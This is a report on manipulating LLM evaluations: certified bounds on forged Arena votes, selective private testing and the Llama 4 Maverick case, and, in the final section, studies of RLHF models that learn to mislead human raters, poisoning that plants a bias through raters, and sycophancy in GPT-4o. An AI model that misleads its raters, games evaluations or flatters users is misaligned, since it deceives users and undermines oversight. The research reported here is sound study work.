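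If A is no better than B, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler's expected wealth never rises above one unit. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a gambler who planned to stop at 20 would expect to finish with more than one unit. This result is called Ville's inequality. A site that waits for the wealth to reach 20 before stating that A is better therefore has at most a 5% chance of making that claim wrongly, even if readers check the total after every vote.

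### From surplus evidence to a number of votes

That guarantee still assumes genuine votes. But a forged win for A can only multiply the wealth by 1 + λ/2, so it adds at most ln(1 + λ/2) to the logarithm of the wealth. Dividing the surplus evidence by this amount gives the tolerance:

$$B = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln K_t - \ln(1/\alpha)}{\ln(1 + \lambda/2)} \right\rfloor$$

Here α is the error rate, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the surplus is negative, the site makes no claim.

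Suppose that A has won 600 votes and lost 400, with no ties, and that the site accepts a 5% error rate. At λ = 0.5,

$$\ln K = 600 \ln 1.25 + 400 \ln 0.75 \approx 18.81$$

The gambler has turned one unit into about 148 million. The natural log of that amount exceeds the log of the 20-unit threshold (ln 20, or about 3.00) by 15.82. Each forged win adds at most 0.223 to the log, and 15.82/0.223 is 70.9, so the claim withstands 70 forged votes. If any 70 of A's wins were removed, the gambler would still end with more than 20 units.

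The attacker can't improve on this by timing the fake votes. The wealth depends only on the numbers of wins and losses, so 50 fake votes in one minute have the same effect as 50 spread over a year.

### Why an altered vote counts about twice

An attacker who changes an existing vote from a loss to a win removes a factor of 0.75 from the gambler's wealth and puts a factor of 1.25 in its place. The wealth grows by 1.25/0.75, or about 1.67, and its logarithm by 0.511. The same surplus of 15.82 therefore covers only 30 altered votes. For any bet, the amount to divide by is

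$$\ln \frac{1 + \lambda/2}{1 - \lambda/2}$$

which is roughly double the amount for a forged vote when λ is small. The raw totals show why. A forged win widens A's lead by one vote, and an altered loss widens it by two.

A visitor with fake accounts can only forge votes. To alter a vote, an attacker must know how it would otherwise have gone, as a paid rater working with a developer or an intruder in the site's records would. Overwriting votes without seeing them counts only as forgery for this purpose, because the attacker can't pick out the votes their favored model lost.

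A tolerance calculated for forged votes can fail when existing votes are altered. Khosravi and Huo simulated votes between two equally good models and changed one model's first 20 losses to wins. Using the tolerance for forged votes led to a false statement in 94% of runs, compared with 3% when using the tolerance for altered votes.

### Choosing the size of the bet

The size of the bet changes the answer a good deal. The table uses the same 600 wins and 400 losses.

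| Bet (λ) | Log wealth | Surplus over ln 20 | Forged votes withstood | Altered votes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −33.98 | None | No claim | No claim |
| 0.5 | 18.81 | 15.82 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 15.04 | 12.05 | 126 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 4.69 | 1.69 | 68 | 33 |
| 0.02 | 1.95 | None | No claim | No claim |

Reducing the bet from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the tolerance, because it cuts the surplus by about a quarter but cuts what a forged vote can add by more than half, from 0.223 to 0.095. A gambler who bets too much goes broke even when betting on the better model, because at λ = 1 a loss halves the gambler's wealth and a win raises it by only half.

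Very small bets require many more votes. When votes split 60 to 40, a gambler betting 0.5 reaches 20 units after about 160 votes, while one betting 0.02 needs about 1,540. Given enough votes, though, the small bets produce the largest tolerances.

The site doesn't know in advance how large A's advantage is, so it can't know the best bet. It also can't pick the best one afterwards, since choosing the luckiest of several gamblers would exaggerate the evidence. Khosravi and Huo instead run 14 gamblers side by side, with bets from 1 down to 0.011. To test whether the claim withstands *b* corrupted votes, they reduce each gambler's wealth by the most that *b* such votes could have added to it, and then take the average:

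$$\Phi(b) = \frac{1}{14} \sum_{k=1}^{14} K^{(k)} e^{-b\,c_k}$$

where *c* is the most that one corrupted vote can add to the log wealth of gambler *k*. The tolerance is the largest *b* for which this average is still at least 20. An average of fair games is also fair, so the 5% guarantee holds. For 600 wins and 400 losses, the result is 109 forged votes or 52 altered ones, somewhat below the 126 and 60 of a site that happened to choose λ = 0.2.

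The best possible figure isn't much higher. A leads by 200 votes in this example, so 200 forged wins could account for the whole lead, and a tolerance has to be below 200 to allow for chance. Khosravi and Huo prove that, for independent votes without ties, no valid method can do substantially better than theirs in the long run.

### Replaying an attack on real votes

To test the method on real data, Khosravi and Huo took three closely matched pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with 6,089 to 6,470 votes each. They drew new sets of votes at random from each pair's votes and rigged them in favour of the slightly weaker model. The table shows how often each method made a false statement, averaged over the three pairs, with 1,000 replays per pair.

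| Method | No attack | 100 forged votes at once | 400 forged votes at once | 100 altered votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval, recalculated every 50 votes | 7% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Gamblers' wealth, no allowance for forgery | 0% | 22% | 99% | 100% |
| Tolerance for forged votes | 0% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Tolerance for altered votes | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The comparison makes the tolerances look slightly better than they are, because they support a weaker kind of statement. After 400 forged wins, the weaker model leads the recorded vote, and the site might well report that this model is better unless attackers forged more than 90 votes. That report counts as a success because it is true, since attackers forged 400. The method keeps the reported tolerance accurate, but a reader who ignores it will still believe the weaker model is better.

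### How much corruption the Arena results withstand

Khosravi and Huo also calculated tolerances for the actual results. They used 1,799,991 votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. About 36% of the votes were ties. Huang and colleagues ran their rigging simulations on the same votes after thinning out the most repeated prompts. The table shows five of the 20 pairs of models that were compared most often.

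| Leader and rival | Votes | Wins minus losses | Forged votes withstood | Altered votes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B over Llama-3-8B | 14,858 | 2,287 | 2,056 | 1,009 |
| Claude 3 Opus over Claude 3 Haiku | 7,510 | 1,480 | 1,301 | 635 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet over Claude 3 Haiku | 6,751 | 400 | 214 | 104 |
| Claude 3 Opus over GPT-4-0125-preview | 7,190 | 222 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo over Claude 3 Opus | 6,470 | 69 | No claim | No claim |

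In the first four rows, ruling out luck takes about 180 to 230 votes of the lead, and each remaining vote lets the ranking withstand almost one more forged vote. A ranking of well-separated models can therefore withstand about 2,000 forged votes, while a lead of 69 votes is too small to support any claim.

These figures apply to one claim at a time. A leaderboard implies a claim about every pair of models, and if each claim had its own 5% risk of error, some would almost certainly be wrong. Khosravi and Huo therefore also calculated tolerances that keep the risk of any error at 5% across all 16,512 possible claims about 129 models, counting "A beats B" and "B beats A" separately. The simplest method raises the gambler's target from 20 units to about 330,000. Their more refined method increased the tolerances by at most one vote.

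This test used only the last 120 days of votes. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were compared 5,868 times, and the claim that GPT-4o was better, tested on its own, withstood 53 forged votes or 26 altered ones. When claims about all pairs were tested together, the evidence was too weak to put GPT-4o ahead at all. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo still held, but the number of forged votes it could withstand fell from 345 to 225. Overall, the method supported claims about 613 of the 1,963 pairs compared in that period, or about 31%.

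A site could tolerate more forged votes by making claims about only a few models. Restricting the test to ten leading models would have raised the tolerance for GPT-4o over GPT-4 Turbo to 280 forged votes. But the guarantee would hold only if the site named the ten before seeing the votes.

A few votes can decide which of two close rivals ranks higher. In Huang, Shen and colleagues' study, removing two votes changed the top model. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Newer models are also hard to separate, even on tests with known answers. Khosravi and Huo applied their method to five such benchmarks, using models from 2025 and 2026, and could not confirm the order of the top two on any of them when making claims about all pairs of models at once.

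Counts like those of Huang, Shen and colleagues and Oyarhoseini and colleagues measure how easily a finished ranking changes, without any guarantee about luck or repeated checking. Adding the guarantee lowers the tolerance only slightly. For the two Llama models, the guaranteed tolerance was 2,056 forged votes, compared with 2,139 for an ordinary 95% interval calculated once, at the end. On Arena pairs with tolerances above 500, the guaranteed tolerance was 90% to 97% of the ordinary one.

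### What a high tolerance leaves open

The tolerance is calculated from the totals of wins and losses, so it can't show whether any votes were forged. For the two Llama models, it would be 2,056 whether attackers had cast none of the votes or 1,500 of them. The reader has to judge how many forged votes are plausible, which depends on how easily an attacker can cast them. One person with many accounts may be able to cast enough votes to exceed a tolerance that sounds large.

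It also applies to direct comparisons between two models, whereas Arena's ranking combines votes on all of them. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, 696 rigged votes put a Gemini model first. If those votes were spread evenly over 128 opponents, each pair would get only five or six, so most well-supported pairwise claims could survive while the order at the top changed. The version for all pairs counts corrupted votes across the whole site, but it still certifies pairwise claims, not the fitted scores.

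Even for a pairwise claim, the method strictly shows only that A had an advantage over B at some point. That means A is better only if the models' chances of winning stay stable. In a simulation where A won 60% of the first 1,000 votes and 40% of the rest, the tolerance disappeared after a median of 420 further votes. Khosravi and Huo offer a second version for the claim that A has been ahead on average so far. On the well-separated Arena pairs, its tolerances were 3% to 9% lower than the first version's.

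The guarantee limits false claims, but an attacker can still block a true one by forging losses for the leader until the site has to withdraw its claim. Blocking the claim that Llama-3-70B ranks above Llama-3-8B would take 1,986 forged votes, but a claim about two closely matched models would take far fewer. The method also doesn't cover an attacker who suppresses genuine votes. A developer who publishes the best of several private versions uses up part of the ranking's tolerance for forged votes.

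A site could publish tolerances without releasing individual votes, since the calculation needs only the vote totals for each pair of systems. Outsiders would still have to trust those totals.

Finally, the method treats every honest vote as sound, including votes swayed by an answer's length or cheerful tone. A model that wins 600 of 1,000 votes because its answers are padded gets the same tolerance of 109 forged votes as one that wins them with better answers.

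## Choosing which model version to submit to the vote

A developer that privately tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality, even when every vote is genuine. It can also use the tests to learn what voters like.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Chatbot Arena gave a few large companies both advantages. They combined records of about 2 million battles with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals and learning that some developers were testing several versions privately.

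### Twenty-seven private versions

A developer could enter an unreleased model under a code name, see its score and withdraw it. To find out who was doing this, Singh and colleagues collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models which company had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They also found 16 Meta versions on the site's leaderboard for image understanding, for a total of 43. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

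These counts are estimates because a model can be wrong about who made it. The three months also coincided with a major Meta release, which may make Meta look more unusual than it was. The platform confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release and said it had done the same for many other developers, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

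### How luck picks the winner

Suppose a developer tests *N* equally good versions. Each version's measured rating is its true rating plus a random error, and σ is the typical size of that error (the standard error). If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the version with the highest rating will look too strong by an average of

$$m_N\,\sigma$$

where *m* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 versions *m* is about 2, so with a standard error of 5 points the winner looks about 10 points better than it is.

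| Versions tested | *m* | Excess if σ = 5 | Excess if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 | 22.5 |

A ten-point rating gain raises a model's chance of beating an equal only from 50% to about 51.4%, but it can change the order of closely matched models. Testing 50 versions instead of 27 adds little more than a point. The number of votes per version matters more. Ignoring ties, a rating against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 6 points with 3,000 votes and about 11 with 1,000.

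In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so a 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. But a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that chance. With margins that wide, the higher of two scores would be about 6 points too high on average.

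They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so part of it probably reflects a real difference in what voters preferred.

### What fresh votes remove

A site can remove the bias that comes from picking the top-rated version by rating that version again, using only votes cast after the developer chose it. The errors in the new rating don't depend on the choice, so they are as likely to lower the rating as to raise it.

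Adding new votes to the old ones corrects an inflated score only gradually. If 3,000 test votes inflate a model's score by 10 points, about 6 of those points remain after 2,000 new votes (10 × 3,000/5,000), and about 5 remain after 3,000 new votes.

In practice the versions also differ in how much voters like them. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, the winner's expected lead over the average version has two parts:

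$$\frac{m_N\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}} + \frac{m_N\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

The top-scoring version's lead over the average version is partly a real difference and partly luck. With 27 versions, if the standard deviation is τ = 10 points for their true scores and σ = 5 points for the measurement error, the lead is about 22 points, of which 18 are real and 4 or 5 are luck. Scoring that version again with fresh votes removes only the part due to luck.

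"Real" here means that voters consistently prefer the version. They may prefer it for its better answers or for its cheerful tone. New voters with the same tastes will reward the tone again. Style control can remove the effect of the features it measures, but a developer comparing 27 versions may find other features that win votes.

### Access to prompts and votes

Private tests also give developers data, because each battle includes a prompt from a real user. Developers who ran their own models received every prompt sent to them. Those whose models ran on another company's servers often had to rely on public data or request a 20% sample. Testing more versions brought in more prompts. When Cohere entered three versions instead of one, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

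Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On the busiest days, a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in as many as 34% of battles. No model from the start-up Reka ever appeared in more than 3.3%.

Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

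To estimate how much this data helps, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. They used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to compare each model's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also gave each model MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU accuracy |
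|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, stayed about the same or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model gets better at one test without getting better in general. They may be right, but MMLU doesn't measure how well a model writes or follows a request, and training on real users' questions could improve both. The experiment shows that training on Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts. Blind ratings on prompts from other sources would show more clearly whether the benefit carries over.

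### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick when it released the model in April 2025. That score put the model second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release*.

The score belonged to Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a different model from the one Meta had released. In its small print, Meta described it as an "experimental chat version" that the company had "optimized for conversationality", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* says users who tried the released model noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers from the leaderboard battles.

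LMArena responded within days that Meta had misread its policy and should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to tighten its rules, and added the released version to the site. That version, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, came 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

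A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But readers could not tell from the label that the score belonged to a model they couldn't download.

A difference of 30 places is unlikely to be luck. Testing the released version exposed the problem. Retesting the experimental version would probably not have done so, because new voters would have liked it too. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from style, since the two versions may also have differed in the quality of their answers. Style probably explains some of it, because the experimental version did worse when the site later began to control for emojis and tone.

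### The platform's reply

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the platform welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed several figures.

LMArena objected mainly to the claim that private testing could add 100 points to a score. It said that the researchers had drawn random numbers with an arbitrary spread, so the result had nothing to do with the site. It estimated that a developer who ran 50 tests would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

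LMArena's estimate of 11 points is close to what the formula above gives for 50 equally good versions with a standard error of 5. In their revised paper of May 2025, Singh and colleagues simulated battles and found a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, although one summary in the paper still gives 100 points for 10. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires measured scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is far more than chance would produce with 3,000 votes each, so either the simulated versions differed in strength or they had far fewer votes. LMArena's figure is a better estimate of the gain from luck alone, but it leaves out what a developer gains by finding the version that voters like most.

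LMArena doesn't consider that second gain a distortion. It argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that any sizeable rise in score has to come from real improvement. If testing helps developers satisfy millions of people, "that's a positive thing", it said in a statement quoted by The Decoder. This defence is reasonable when voters prefer a version because it is more useful to them, but weaker when they prefer it for its emojis. It doesn't apply when the developer releases a different version.

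The two sides also disagreed about open models' share of the leaderboard's data. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% as the correct one. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, since the lower figure covers only models with fully open-source licences and leaves out other downloadable models such as Llama and Gemma. The researchers' own figures for the two groups (8.9% and 29.7%) add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

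LMArena was also right that the training experiment provides little evidence about Chatbot Arena scores. Singh and colleagues report a "112%" improvement, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they measured it on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge instead of human votes.

LMArena defended its fairness by saying that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. It said that since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, counting those that process images, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also said that it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to give visitors a better experience.

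The published rules weaken the charge of secrecy, but readers could not learn from them how many versions had been tested to produce a particular score. LMArena left private battles out of the data it released, and in its reply it did not dispute the count of 27 versions for Meta.

### The rules since then

LMArena (2025) revised its policy on 27 May so that, if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, the site would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. A developer could avoid the label by testing exactly 10 versions, but the top scorer among 10 equally good versions would still be overrated by almost 8 points on average if each score had a standard error of 5 points.

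In September 2025 Arena introduced a broader label, "preliminary", for any model that it had tested anonymously before release. According to Arena's changelog, the label stays until the model has enough fresh votes. In the policy, Arena doesn't specify how many are enough or whether the earlier votes still count. In July 2026 Arena recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, and gave no reason. Doing this for every model would remove all the luck that private testing adds to scores.

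The table compares the main recommendations with the policy that Arena published on 30 April 2026.

| Singh and colleagues' recommendation | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Developers see results privately and can withdraw versions |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at once | Several versions allowed, with no stated limit except capacity |
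| List all the models removed from battles | Adopted |
| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | Arena decides which models to remove |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | Mostly equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models |

Removing a model can affect the rankings because the retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the mix of tasks changed, and retiring one halfway through changed the order of the other three. They also counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles by 2025. The site had officially listed only 47 of them as retired.

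The 2026 rules deal more directly with the Maverick problem. Arena ranks only models that the public can already use or that the developer promises to release within two weeks. For an unreleased model, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or suppress the result.

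The April policy also allowed a developer to choose a public model's system prompt. Alazraki and colleagues showed that trained preambles, which are instructions of this kind, can raise LLM judges' scores without improving the answers, but they did not test this on voters. A later version of Arena's policy no longer mentions the option but keeps the rules on private versions. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to those rules in its updates from 4 November to 3 December 2026.

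Readers therefore still can't tell whether a model's developer tested one version or 27. If they knew the number, they could allow for it with a small adjustment. In the method from *Certified Corruption Budgets*, the adjustment for publishing the best of several versions grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions.

### Selling evaluations to the companies in the ranking

Arena now earns money from the developers it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that provides detailed analyses of how models perform with the site's users (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Investment researchers at Sacra report that customers pay based on how many battles, votes and prompts they use. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January (HedgeCo.Net, 2026, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200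 Million Series B*).

The paid service gives Arena a reason to keep the rules that Singh and colleagues criticised, though it can't explain why those rules existed, because it began about five months after they published their study. A strict limit on the number of versions would reduce Arena's income, since a customer that pays to test 27 versions is worth more than one that tests three. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the private testing developers pay for, and the policy doesn't mention a fee.

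Arena also has a commercial reason to protect the ranking, because developers would pay less for results nobody trusted. The payments are not evidence that it has favoured a customer. But Arena now profits from testing while deciding how many private tests to allow and how much to reveal about them, and outsiders see only a fraction of its data.

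## Answers and interfaces that steer human raters

Some Chatbot Arena voters are careless or dishonest, but even a rater who reads carefully and votes honestly can be steered. An answer's faults may be hard to notice, and the rating page may draw attention to one quality at the expense of others. Developers often control both the answers and the page, and they can steer raters without meaning to.

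### Training on approval

In RLHF, a model can win more approval by making fewer mistakes or by making its mistakes harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested which happens.

The study compared raters' approval with correctness on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

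The raters judged one output at a time, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after RLHF, and earned more for correct verdicts. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's verdicts on similar arguments. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own, and this reward correlated with their verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one rater's verdicts did with another's (0.63).

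| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the second reward, raters did worse than chance.

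Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone or trained them on examples of deception. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the raters' mistakes. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

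Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, the invented evidence was more convincing, and the causal errors were subtler. One argument included made-up economic statistics about open-access publishing, which a rater gave as a reason for agreeing.

The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, with fewer of the small helper functions that make a program easy to follow. Raters therefore relied more on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them.

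Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors with a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### How much the training set-up contributed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the reading model could rarely have learned to answer correctly. The code cut each passage to fit a 482-token limit, although the average passage had about 5,000 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but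 couldn't check it.

When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from providing the passages.

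According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic because human judges can't check everything either. The comparison is partly fair, since a rater reading 240 words a minute would get through only about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. But a rater can look up a suspicious quotation, which this reward model could not do.

The programming result is less affected. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

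Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their corrected rerun doesn't change the finding that Wen and colleagues' raters accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. The rerun does cast doubt on how often ordinary RLHF produces such misleading models. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they expect the effect to be smaller than the original figures suggest.

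### A bias that travels with quality

Raters can also pass on a bias without making any mistakes. In RLHF, the model under training usually writes the answers that people compare. If its better answers happen to share an irrelevant habit, raters will choose them for their quality, but the data will include only which answers they chose. A reward model trained on that data may learn to reward the habit too. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model whose better answers share such a habit.

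Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to write two kinds of answer whenever a prompt contained a certain common phrase. One kind was helpful and safe but repeatedly mentioned "AI". The other didn't use the word and was poor, often telling the user to do something harmful. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair. Only the better answer mentioned AI in 41.2% of pairs, and only the worse one did in 0.1%.

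GPT-4.1 had no taste for the word itself. When two answers were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time.

Hahm and colleagues checked these rankings with a survey of 20 people, who each picked the best and worst of four answers to 50 prompts. They excluded seven responses that named the same answer as both best and worst, leaving 993. In 36.05% of these, the best answer mentioned AI and the worst did not, while the reverse was true in 1.31%. So when only one of the two mentioned AI, raters preferred that answer 96% of the time. They had good reason to, since the alternative was often bad advice.

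The reward model nevertheless learned to score answers containing "AI" higher, doing so in 76.9% of new pairs with similar content. Training the original model on these preferences raised the share of its answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%.

The bias can spread even if the reward model has no liking for it. Suppose a developer generates *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If a share *p* of the answers contain the bias, and those answers are always better than the rest, the chance of keeping a biased one is

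$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

In a version of the experiment without the special phrase, 45.4% of single answers mentioned AI. From that rate, the formula predicts 70% for the best of two answers and 91% for the best of four. Hahm and colleagues measured 65.0% and 81.6%, which are lower because some of the answers without the word were good. In the main experiment, selecting answers with four outside reward models also increased the bias, even though all four preferred answers without "AI" when content was similar.

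The same method worked for nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, and claims that one sex is superior. Someone who supplied the starting model, or part of its training data, could use this to promote a brand through raters who had no interest in it.

The bias grows only if biased answers are already better than the others. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share of biased ones from 11.0% to 33.2% when they were only slightly better, but did not raise it when the two kinds were about equally good. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created this link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training.

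WARM, InfoRM and RRM are three kinds of reward model designed to resist misleading patterns. WARM, which averages several reward models, did nothing to stop the bias, which reached 100%. InfoRM and RRM held it to 59% and 67%, but the models trained with them beat the starting model in only 64% and 70% of comparisons, against more than 90% with WARM. Collecting fresh preferences and retraining the reward model suppressed most of the bias's growth by the fifth round. By then nearly all the new answers mentioned AI, so the word no longer distinguished winners from losers. Quality also improved more slowly in that round.

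A detection method looked for prompts on which a model's answers formed two separate groups with different rewards. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and two for an ordinary model. But when used to identify which prompts contained the special phrase, it had a false-positive rate of 56%.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

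OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish measurements of how much each change contributed.

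Results from OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

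The user trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and side-by-side preferences. A model trained to get favourable clicks should do well in a trial that counts them, regardless of how it gets them. Only the expert testers, who judged the model's behaviour by other standards, gave a warning.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block a release over the model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

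### How much flattery people want

Controlled experiments show that people reward flattery, but only up to a point. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a less agreeable model's, trusted the sycophantic model more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) varied the level of support in answers about conflicts at work and in personal life. Ratings rose as the answers went from critical to neutral or mildly supportive, then fell when the support became flattery. Participants in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) liked an assistant that acknowledged their views, but some distrusted one that always agreed, and one participant compared it to a "yes man". A developer who trains on approval may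 therefore end up with a model that flatters mildly, which is harder to notice than extreme flattery.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were agreeable to different degrees, and the default had no special instructions. In a test where a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first persona was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most agreeable one 8.7%.

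They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the personas and another 198 use one for feedback on emails. People rated the accurate persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The agreeable personas scored no better than the default, possibly because the default was already quite agreeable. GPT-5.6-Sol graded the final emails and found no significant difference in quality across personas.

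The policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, had no correct answer, and the participants never saw the accuracy test, so these ratings don't show that people prefer false answers. The participants may have disliked being contradicted. But a developer who chose between the four personas by user satisfaction would still have rejected the one that best withstood pressure.

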